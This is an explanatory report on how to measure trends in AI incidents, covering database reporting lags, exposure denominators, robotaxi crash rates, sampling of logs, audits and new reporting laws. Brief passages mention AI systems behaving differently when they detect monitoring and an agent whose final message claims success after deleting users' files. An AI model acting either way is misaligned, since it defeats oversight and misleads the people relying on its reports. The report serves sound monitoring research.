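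Hidden AI harms can accumulate like undiscovered species. Suppose ten lenders a year start using discriminatory models, and each undiscovered case has a 10% chance of coming to light in any year. Annual discoveries will rise from 1 in the first year to about 6.5 in the tenth, even though the number of new cases each year stays the same. If a regulator then stops all new cases, people will still discover about 5.9 old ones the following year. That is only 10% fewer than the year before, so the regulation will seem to have had little effect.

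### Event dates and entry dates

Delays in recording can create a false decline or a false increase, depending on whether the analyst counts incidents by event date or entry date. Counts by event date are too low at the end of the series because recent incidents are still missing. Counts by entry date don't need later revision, but they can rise when editors add old incidents, so they measure the editors' work as much as the harm.

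The AIID added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. Only 56 of the last 148 happened between May and July. Another 35 happened earlier in 2026, 41 in 2025 and 12 between 2020 and 2024, and four have no date.

In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added two cases that were late for different reasons. One involved a police lieutenant in Kansas who had used a license-plate reader to track his estranged wife. His arrest had made the local news in October 2022, almost four years earlier. The other was a knife attack on three children in Zürich on October 1, 2024. The attack was publicly known at the time, but the attacker's use of ChatGPT to plan it became public only later, in the indictment. Editors could have shortened the first delay by searching better, but not the second.

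The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of "reporting lag", defined as the time between an incident and the publication of its first report. This is useful for studying the press, but it leaves out the time between that report and its entry in the database. The Kansas case, for example, would probably show a short lag. An analyst who used the chart to correct recent totals would therefore correct them too little.

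Lawsuits can add years to the delay. Atherton reports that the database's February to April batch included an allegation that a navigation system had contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery in 2022. Other suits come quickly, such as one filed in January 2026 that blamed ChatGPT for a man's suicide two months earlier. If people harmed in 2025 go to court in 2028, the database's total for 2025 will rise then. AIM gathers articles about an event for only four days, so it is more likely to list such a lawsuit as a new event in 2028.

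The triangle relies on late reports arriving on a steady schedule, and special searches for old cases disrupt that schedule. Suppose a database has 100 incidents for last year and 100 for this year, and editors then search one country's press and find 20 more for each. Both years now have 120. An analyst sees that last year's total grew by 20% after the year ended, mistakes this for normal late reporting, and raises this year's total from 120 to 144. The Kosovo search could cause this error. Analysts can avoid it by leaving out the results of special searches, provided the editors label them.

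Event dates are sometimes doubtful too. Paeth and colleagues point out that some harms have no clear start or end. In the May to July batch, a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager is dated July 2026, so it looks like a new incident that the editors entered almost immediately. Two other incidents are dated January 1, 2020, which looks like a placeholder for a year or a longer period.

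### How much past totals have changed

Successive editions of the AI Index give a rough measure of late entries. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024) lists 123 AIID incidents for 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reports 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4%, which implies a total of 149 for 2023.

| Edition | Latest year | Year before |
|---|---|---|
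| 2024 | 123 (for 2023) | 93 (for 2022, from the stated growth) |
| 2025 | 233 (for 2024) | 149 (for 2023, from the stated growth) |
| 2026 | 362 (for 2025) | 233 (for 2024) |

The total for 2023 therefore grew by 21% between editions, from 123 to 149. The first figure was at most 83% complete, even when measured only against the incidents the AIID would eventually hold. The AI Index evidently doesn't count incidents by the date they were entered, because such a count couldn't have grown this way. Reuel's edition and the next both state in a footnote that totals for past years change.

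The revision makes growth in 2024 look too low, because the 56.4% rate compares a new total for 2024 with a total for 2023 that had gained another year of late entries. Comparing the first published figures, 123 and 233, gives a rise of 89%. Dividing 233 by 0.83 to allow for late entries gives about 282, which is also 89% above 149. This assumes that 2024's incidents were added on the same schedule as 2023's, and one revision is weak evidence for that. The database probably grew faster than the published rate, but this doesn't show whether more incidents occurred.

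The 55% rise for 2025 is harder to judge because Stanford HAI's 2026 edition still gives 233 incidents for 2024. If that number was carried over from the previous edition, both totals are first counts and the comparison is fair. If it is a new count, the 2024 total did not grow on net in a year, so late entries must have followed a different schedule than before.

The count of 362 incidents for 2025 is already out of date. Between May and July 2026, the AIID added 41 incidents from 2025, which raises the total by 11% to at least 403, assuming the editors removed none. A revision as large as the one for 2023 would bring the total to about 438.

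The AIID publishes downloadable snapshots of its whole database, so analysts could replace these rough figures with a proper triangle by counting each year's incidents in every archived snapshot. Until then, a year's first count is best compared with the first counts of other years. If the next AI Index lists 400 incidents for 2026, that will be a 10% rise from the first count of 362, but it will look like a slight decline from the updated count of 403.

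## Dividing incidents by use

Suppose the number of incidents has doubled even after an analyst corrects for uneven coverage, growing reporting effort and late entries. To find out whether AI became more dangerous or people used it more, she has to divide incidents by exposure, and the result depends on how she measures exposure.

### Choosing a denominator

A coding agent might wrongly delete users' files 100 times in one year and 300 times in the next, with every case recorded.

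| Denominator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Incidents per million, year 1 | Incidents per million, year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 2 million | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Tasks | 100 million | 600 million | 1 | 0.5 | −50% |
| Agent hours | 10 million | 150 million | 10 | 2 | −80% |

All three rates are correct. The average user is more likely to lose files than before because she now gives the agent 300 tasks a year instead of 100. But each task is half as risky, and each hour of work is a fifth as risky. A firm estimating how many of its staff will lose files needs the per-user rate, while someone deciding whether to hand over one more task needs the per-task rate.

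Doubling a good denominator would double the number of incidents, other things being equal. The number of users fails this test when each person uses AI more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, therefore advises insurers to base premiums on how much AI a customer uses, and not only on its revenue or headcount. The number of tasks can also fail the test. According to the report, the length of task that agents can complete without help doubles about every four months, so a typical task may be much bigger than it was a year earlier, with more chances to go wrong.

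The choice of denominator also changes the trend in wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two US cases in 2023 and two in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology rose from 25% to 27% in that time, while police searches on one commercial system doubled. Documented wrongful arrests therefore fell by about 7% per jurisdiction but by half per search. Two cases a year are far too few for either rate to be reliable.

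No single measure of use works as a denominator for a whole database. The AIID's yearly total combines robotaxi crashes, deepfake scams and deaths linked to chatbots, and neither miles driven nor the number of conversations would suit all of them. An analyst who wants a rate has to start with a narrower set of incidents.

### From a question to a classification

Mengesha and colleagues phrase each question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For robotaxis, the question might be how many crashes with injuries or property damage happen per million miles driven by autonomous vehicles on US roads in a year.

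The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. The framework ranks evidence in four tiers:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
- Tier 2 is an estimate pieced together from partial sources.
- Tier 3 is a range supplied by experts.
- Tier 4 is no estimate at all. Analysts should abstain if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

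An incident rate is only as reliable as the weaker of its two estimates, the number of incidents and the amount of use. Incident databases mainly provide a minimum for the first, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record.

Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per unit of exposure. The question falls into one of four classes, depending on that change and the change in exposure.

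| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish one of the directions, the question is unclassifiable. The classes describe only direction, so a "mitigating" harm can still be large and growing if use grows faster than the rate falls. They also depend on only two periods, so a sharp rise that reverses within one of them goes unnoticed.

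### Harmful chatbot conversations

The framework's main case study is about US users who seek support from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Nobody publishes how many of these conversations go wrong, so Mengesha and colleagues built a tier 2 estimate in three steps.

1. They estimated the number of Americans who use any chatbot in a given week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI platforms and the share of its users in the US. The result rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
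2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. This gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests. This share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

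Harm rose 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 56% of its 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence.

The fall in the rate comes entirely from the third step. The number of conversations is a factor in both harm and exposure, so dividing harm by exposure cancels it and leaves only the average share of undesired responses, which fell from 60% to a third. If the estimate of users were ten times too high in both years, the rate would be the same. By assumption, the rate stayed flat for 19 months, then dropped when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and updated it in October.

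OpenAI measured these shares on conversations it chose for being challenging, where chatbots probably respond worse than usual, so the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million may be too high. The tests also lack data for models older than GPT-4o, and some users stayed with older models after GPT-5 came out. A bigger assumption is that every other company's chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had 70% of the conversations in 2025 and every conversation on other chatbots went wrong, the overall share would be 53% (0.7 × 33% + 30%). Even in this extreme case, the rate fell from 60%, provided that OpenAI's figures are right and the other chatbots also started at 60%.

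### How sure the classifier is

To allow for errors in the estimates, the analyst gives each of the four numbers an uncertainty factor *u*. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many possible values for each number from

*X* = estimate × *e*^(*σZ*), with *σ* = ln(*u*) / 1.96

where *Z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With *H* for harm and *E* for exposure, each set of draws gives two trends:

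change in exposure = ln(*E*₂ / *E*₁)

change in harm per exposure = ln(*H*₂ / *H*₁) − ln(*E*₂ / *E*₁)

A trend between −0.05 and 0.05 (roughly 5% either way) counts as flat, and a draw with a flat trend is unclassifiable. Every other draw falls into one of the four classes.

For the chatbot case, Mengesha and colleagues used factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With these factors, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The classifier uses the difference between these percentages, about 68%, as the confidence score for the direction. Exposure rises in practically every draw, so uncertainty about its direction hardly lowers this score. The remaining 32% goes to "unclassifiable", and the other classes share the 68% in proportion to their draws. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

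These percentages are probably too cautious because the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from exposure. If an error in exposure carried over to harm, and harm remained uncertain by a factor of 2 overall, the result would be about 80% mitigating, 15% unclassifiable and 5% escalating. But the uncertainty factors are rough judgments, and an analyst who distrusted OpenAI's tests would choose larger ones.

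### The same question in the databases

Dividing database matches by the same exposure gives very different trends.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | Change per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | −44% |
| All AIID matches | 2 | 12 | +100% |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 0% |
| All AIM matches | 8 | 77 | +221% |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 0% |

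Using all AIID matches would make chatbots appear to have become twice as dangerous per conversation, and using AIM without removing duplicates would make them appear three times as dangerous. Individual cases grew exactly as fast as use in both databases, but this agreement means little with so few cases. Allowing for chance alone, the AIID's rise from two to six cases is compatible with anything from an 80% fall in the rate to a tenfold rise.

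If the estimate of harmful conversations is right, the number of individual AIID cases per harmful conversation rose 1.8-fold. This could be due to better recording or to a change in how often a bad response leads to the serious harm that the databases mostly record.

The databases barely affected the published classification. The AIID's matches for 2025 amount to at most about 110,000 harms, less than 3% of the estimated 4 million, so using that figure as a lower bound hardly changes the simulation.

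### Counting driverless-car crashes

Driverless cars are the best-measured AI deployment, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report their crashes since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle needs a tow. Companies report less serious crashes monthly. The order applies if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

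Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and the classifier rates the trend as 91% mitigating.

That confidence seems too high, because the reporting rules changed on June 16, 2025. Before then, companies had to report any crash with property damage. Now they don't have to report a crash if another vehicle hit the driverless car, the damage was no more than $1,000 and nothing more serious happened, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the agency wanted to filter out many crashes in which someone else hit a stationary car. The new order also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash by different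 companies.

Mengesha and colleagues don't adjust for this change. It probably can't explain the whole fall, because it would have had to remove about 740 crashes from the reports in six and a half months, while companies reported 1,021 in the full year. But if 600 of the 1,021 reports came after the change, and the new rule had cut their number by 30%, companies would have filed about 1,280 reports in 2025 under the old rule, or 6.8 per million miles, and the rate would have fallen by 27% instead of 42%.

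The mileage is also uncertain. To estimate it for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues divided the total miles of Waymo, the largest US operator, by its share of all driverless miles. They averaged two figures for this share, 49% and 68%. But 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as its competitors. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles with the 49% share and about 7.5 with the 68% share. If the higher share is right and the new rule also cut reports by 30%, the rate was about 9.3, so it hardly fell.

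NHTSA can't settle the question, because companies don't have to tell it how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. On its crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that the counts are not adjusted for exposure, and that a manufacturer whose cars send back more data may report more crashes for that reason alone. This particularly affects driver-assistance systems in private cars, where the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. For driverless cars, crashes that set off an airbag are a more reliable basis for a trend, because they still had to be reported after the 2025 change.

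### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rates don't depend on guesses about how far its cars have driven. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
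|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo has an interest in the result when it judges its own safety, but it takes its crash data from the reports to NHTSA and offers the data for download, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. They leave out freeways and give more weight to crashes by human drivers in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, but they can't adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars would perform elsewhere.

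Crash rates for human drivers come from police reports, but many drivers never call the police. Waymo uses NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If so, police records contain only 68% of injury crashes, and dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 corrects for the missing ones.

Before the correction, the police-reported rate was about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.68). Using that rate would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%, and the number of injury crashes it avoided from about 840 to 510. The next table shows how the comparison depends on the assumed share.

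| Human injury crashes that go unreported | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.56 | −74% |
| 20% | 3.20 | −79% |
| 32% | 3.77 | −82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | −87% |

Waymo's rate is much lower than the human rate in every row, so it is lower whether or not the human rate is corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, because it knows of no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. If some of these human crashes also go unreported, the true difference is larger than the published one.

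The correction matters much more for minor crashes. Waymo's page gives two figures for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%, and cites the same study for both. If police recorded ten such crashes per million miles, the actual number would be 25 using the first figure and 33 using the second. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers without correcting for unreported crashes would be very unfair to robotaxis, whose sensors detect even slight bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

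Under-reporting may also vary between cities. The human injury rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rates are closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. Waymo therefore appears to cut injury crashes by 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, and most of that gap comes from the human rates. San Francisco's streets may be more dangerous, or its police may record a larger share of minor injuries, and we can't tell which from the national figure of 32%.

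It is also easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human drivers cover 100 miles each and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles, so Waymo compares itself with the human rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who used 1.9 as the benchmark would overstate the danger of any robotaxi fleet relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.8.

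Recent trends are hard to see in Waymo's updates because each one covers all the miles the company has driven. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes after 170 million miles. Waymo (2026) gave the same figure in its June update, after 220 million miles, and it was unchanged at 271 million. If the injury rate had doubled over the last 51 million miles, the reduction would have fallen only to about 79%. An analyst looking for a trend should subtract each update's crashes and miles from those in the next update and calculate a separate rate for each period.

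### An incident index for insurers

Trout and colleagues wanted to measure general-purpose AI incidents relative to use, much as road deaths are measured per mile. No single source provides this rate, so they built one index of incidents and another of use, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages AIID entries about generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and separate series for OpenAI and Anthropic that combine enforcement actions, such as account bans, with reports of child-exploitation material. The usage index averages user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double.

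By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per use fell to 3.77 / 19.26, or about 20% of the 2023 level. But the result depends heavily on which incident and usage series are compared. AIID entries per dollar of business spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level in two years, a drop of about 70% a year. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025, the only year covered by both series.

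Trout and colleagues discuss how each source can mislead.

| Source | Main problem | Likely effect on incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | Public attention grows, but routine incidents get less coverage | Too high or too low |
| Company enforcement figures | Companies detect more, and the figures include harms they prevented | Too high |
| Lawsuits | Filings depend on lawyers' interest as well as on harm | Too high or too low |
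| Business spending | Falling prices hide some of the growth in use | Too high |
| User numbers | They miss growth in use per person | Too high |
| Tokens | Newer models use many more tokens for small gains | Too low |

They suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs growing attention in the AIID, which would make the true fall in incidents per use smaller than the recorded one. They also had to leave out a bulk action in 2024, when OpenAI dropped a feature and automatically removed users' shared links. These removals made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, so including them would have raised that count at least fivefold with no change in how people used or misused the chatbot.

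Trout and colleagues tested the result by removing one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, and the exception comes mostly from missing data for 2023. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single series, but the test would not reveal a bias shared by most of the incident sources. If the chance of recording an incident had halved, for instance, the true rate would have fallen by about 61% instead of 80%. Worse recording could explain the whole fall only if incidents in 2025 were about a fifth as likely to be recorded as in 2023. That is hard to believe, so the true rate probably did fall, though Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

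In the index, a chatbot's invented refund policy and a death each count as one incident. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, citing the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident grew tenfold, losses per use would double. An insurer would have to raise its price per use even though incidents had become rarer.

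### Deliberate misuse

Dividing by use works best for accidents. A robotaxi company, for example, knows how far its cars drive. For misuse, the equivalent of distance driven is the number of attempted attacks, which nobody knows because criminals don't report how many people they try to deceive and hardly anybody records the attempts that fail.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms but abandoned the attempt. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at large financial organizations fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in who contributes to Verizon's data, and most breaches in the sector involved organizations of unknown size. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

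Deepfake investment scams also can't be classified. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints about investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. It reported the number that mentioned AI (about 4,400) only for 2025, so a trend in AI-related complaints can't be calculated. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or consumer body. A rise in that share to 7.3% would account for the entire increase in complaints.

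The denominator is even less certain. About 249 million American adults use the internet and could see such a scam. That number has barely changed since 2023, so complaints per adult online rose by about half. If scam attempts quadrupled, which some security firms' figures make plausible, complaints per attempt fell by 62%. The classifier can't use the number of adults online, because it labels any question with flat exposure unclassifiable, and would do so even if scams per adult had risen tenfold.

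Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a crude estimate of the number of people attacked would be more informative than the number who could be attacked. But attackers also decide how many people to target. Suppose a scammer sends 1,000 messages a week and deceives ten people. With AI he sends 10,000, including to people he wouldn't have bothered with before, and deceives 50. Success per message has halved, so the framework would classify the trend as mitigating, although no safeguard has improved and he has five times as many victims.

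## Monitoring with constant effort

The corrections described so far all try to reconstruct recording effort after people have collected the records. When ecologists have the choice, they fix the effort in advance by sending observers to the same places every year with the same instructions. Analysts of AI incidents could do something similar with news, company logs, audits or surveys.

### How the Breeding Bird Survey works

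The British Trust for Ornithology (BTO) launched the UK's Breeding Bird Survey in 1994. Volunteers count birds in over 3,500 of the country's roughly 254,000 one-kilometre squares. According to BTO's *Survey design*, organizers draw the squares at random within each region and assign them to volunteers, so volunteers can't pick their favorite sites.

A volunteer visits the square once to plan a route and twice to count, first between April and mid-May and again at least four weeks later. She starts early in the morning, walks two parallel one-kilometre lines, and writes down every bird she sees or hears and roughly how far away it was. She also logs the weather and her start and finish times. Each count takes about 90 minutes. If she finds no skylarks, the square gets a zero for skylarks.

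The fixed route and method keep the recording probability roughly constant. Because the squares are drawn at random, their selection does not depend on the birds in them, so the correlation *ρ* in Meng's formula is close to zero, unlike in the heather records, where volunteers had chosen their own squares. The survey can therefore give a good trend from about 1.4% of the country.

Regions with more birdwatchers get more squares. If volunteers cover one square in 50 in one region and one in 200 in another, BTO weights the counts by 50 and 200 respectively. This is inverse-probability weighting with known probabilities.

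Volunteers also miss years. BTO therefore fits a model in which each count depends on the square and the year:

log(expected count) = square effect + year effect

Suppose observers count 20 skylarks in one square and 4 in another. The next time, they count 10 in the first square and don't visit the second. Adding up the counts gives a drop from 24 to 10, or 58%. The model assumes that the second square changed by the same proportion as the first and fills in a 2, so the drop is from 24 to 12, or 50%.

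Counts can drift even with this design. Organizers drop a square if the landowner refuses access or the terrain is dangerous, so the survey covers only land that people can walk on. A new volunteer may hear better than the previous one. If warmer springs made birds sing earlier, counts between fixed dates would detect fewer of them.

Random squares are also bad at finding rare species. A bird that lives in 250 squares would be in only three or four of those surveyed. Casual sightings can fill some of these gaps if they are calibrated against the survey. Suppose the survey shows no national change in herons, but casual heron records from the surveyed squares rise from 200 to 300. Then recording effort has probably grown 1.5-fold. Suppose also that casual records rise from 100 to 120 in a county with too few surveyed squares to estimate its own trend. If effort grew as fast there as elsewhere,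 herons in the county declined by 20% (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8).

### Four designs for AI

The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, with over 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a lack of trusted standards for monitoring and no settled view on how often to do it. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. NIST's report catalogs problems and doesn't propose a monitoring design, but four designs seem feasible.

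| Design | What it would detect | Who holds the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel of news sources | Harms that reach the press | Publishers and news archives | Reading time |
| Random sample of logs | Harmful outputs that nobody reported | AI companies | Review and privacy protection |
| Scheduled audits | Failures inside institutions | Organizations that use AI | Auditors and legal access |
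| Repeated user surveys | Harms that people noticed but didn't report | Survey organizations | Interviews |

A news panel is the constant-effort method that takes the least work. An analyst might pick 50 outlets, run the same search terms on them every quarter and read every result. If the search returns 2,000 articles and each takes three minutes to read, a quarter's work takes 100 hours. When a search of the panel's Kenyan papers finds nothing, the analyst can record a zero for that quarter.

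The panel keeps the analyst's effort constant, but not the journalists'. If journalists lose interest in deepfake scams, the count will fall even if the scams don't, so the analyst still needs a comparison series. Outlets also close, and search terms such as the Loss of Control Observatory's list of product names go out of date. The analyst could count results from new terms separately for a year before adding them to the total, to see how much of any rise they cause.

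### Sampling logs at a constant rate

An AI company could check a random sample of one in every 10,000 conversations for harm, without waiting for news reports. Suppose users hold 100 million conversations in the first year, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The company checks 10,000 and finds about 10 harmful ones. In the second year, use triples and the harm rate halves, so the company checks 30,000 and finds about 15. The count rises by half, as does the true number of harmful conversations. Dividing the count by the number checked also gives the right harm rate, which falls from 0.1% to 0.05%.

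But counts of 10 and 15 are too small to rely on. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, the company would need to check about 47,000 conversations in each period. To detect a halving of a harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, it would need about 4.7 million.

Reading 47,000 conversations at two minutes each would take almost 1,600 hours, so a company would probably have a language model screen them first. If 47 of the conversations were harmful and the model wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, it would produce about 235 false alarms, so people would have to check the flagged conversations. A new screening model might also be stricter than the old one, which the company could detect by having both models score the same stored conversations.

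Outsiders would struggle to take such a sample. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. If a company leaves out its business customers and their use grows, the sample will cover a shrinking part of what its AI does. For open models that people run themselves, there may be no central logs to sample.

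AI agents also require more detailed logs than chatbots. A reviewer who sees only an agent's final message might read that it finished the task and not learn that it deleted the user's files. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. They recommend that developers keep activity logs and make them available to investigators.

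Even complete chatbot logs miss harms that happen outside the conversation. A scammer's request for a polite letter looks harmless, and the person who receives the letter may never use the chatbot.

OpenAI's figures on undesired responses about suicide, which Mengesha and colleagues used, are a partial example of a published rate. The test conversations were deliberately challenging, so the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

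### Audits and surveys

An auditor could check a lender's credit model for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. A standing panel might consist of 200 lenders, hospitals and police forces, drawn at random from those that use AI and tested every year with equivalent cases. If each audit took five days, the work would require four or five full-time auditors. They would need a legal right of access, because careful organizations are more likely to volunteer.

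Participants in NIST's workshops noted that outside evaluations are often one-off events, which can't show a trend. But repeated audits change what they measure, because a lender that expects a test every year has a reason to fix its model. The panel may therefore become safer than other lenders. Replacing a fifth of the panel each year would reveal this, because newcomers would do worse than long-standing members. Rao and colleagues cite concerns that an AI system may behave differently when it detects monitoring, so test cases should look like ordinary work.

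Surveys can reach people whose AI use leaves no central log, but they also need large samples. If 2% of adults say that AI harmed them in the past year, a survey would need about 14,000 people in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%.

A pop-up in the app would be cheaper, but Rao and colleagues quote a warning that most people ignore pop-ups and only unhappy users respond. Suppose 2% of users had a bad experience, and 30% of them respond but only 3% of the others do. About 17% of the responses would report a bad experience. If the unhappy users' response rate rose to 45%, that share would be 23%, even though users' experiences hadn't changed.

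A random sample with the same questions each year reduces this problem, but people's understanding of the questions can still change. Someone who had never heard of voice cloning in 2024 might have blamed a cloned voice's odd sound on a bad phone line. Asking whether a caller imitated a relative's voice, without mentioning AI, would make answers more comparable from year to year.

### Reporting laws as changes in effort

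A law that requires companies to report incidents can suddenly raise the probability that an incident is recorded, but only for the companies, systems and harms it covers. Three such laws are taking effect at different times.

| Law | Duty starts | Usual deadline | First public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In practice, probably December 2027 | 15 days | None required |
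| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | From January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | From January 2028 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but an amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the text of Article 73, so the duty is formally in force, but companies will probably file few reports before the high-risk rules apply. A separate duty for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" has applied since August 2025.

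Reports under Article 73 could then rise for years even if incidents don't. According to the amendment's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, most high-risk systems already on the market will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Suppose there are 1,000 such systems, each with one serious incident a year, and companies replace or redesign a fifth of them annually. If companies report every incident the law covers, reports will climb from 200 to 1,000 a year in five years, while incidents stay at 1,000 a year. Reports could jump again in August 2030, when systems intended for public authorities must comply whatever their age.

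National counts may also put harms in the wrong country. For some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the provider must report to the EU's AI Office. The Office passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. An analyst who adds up national files could therefore list a harm in Poland under Ireland, and would count it twice if they also included the AI Office's file.

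The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to align with the OECD's incident framework where possible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025). This would make the EU's figures easier to compare with other data. AI CERTs lists shorter deadlines in the draft for the most serious cases: ten days for deaths and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Early counts could therefore include too high a share of severe incidents until the other reports arrive.

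The two US state laws are much narrower. They apply to a handful of frontier AI developers and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, cover catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also invites confidential reports from the public, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

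Yearly totals under California's law will need careful interpretation. According to the law's text on CounselStack, each summary covers the incidents that the office has *reviewed* since the last one, so an incident from November 2026 that officials review in February 2027 could appear in the 2028 summary. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so hiring more reviewers could raise the total.

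New York's law resembles California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says legislators amended it to align the two. But the deadlines start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, while New York's 72 hours run from when a developer has good reason to believe one occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). New York's files may therefore include more suspicions that turn out to be wrong. Developers will often have to report the same incident to both states, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

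Suppose a database covers two regions where the number of incidents stays constant. Region A has 2,000 entries a year. Region B has 200, half of them for harms that a new law will cover. After the law starts, B's yearly entries for the covered harms rise from 100 to 800, and its entries for other harms rise from 100 to 120. The database's total rises 33%, from 2,200 to 2,920, and the increase comes entirely from B.

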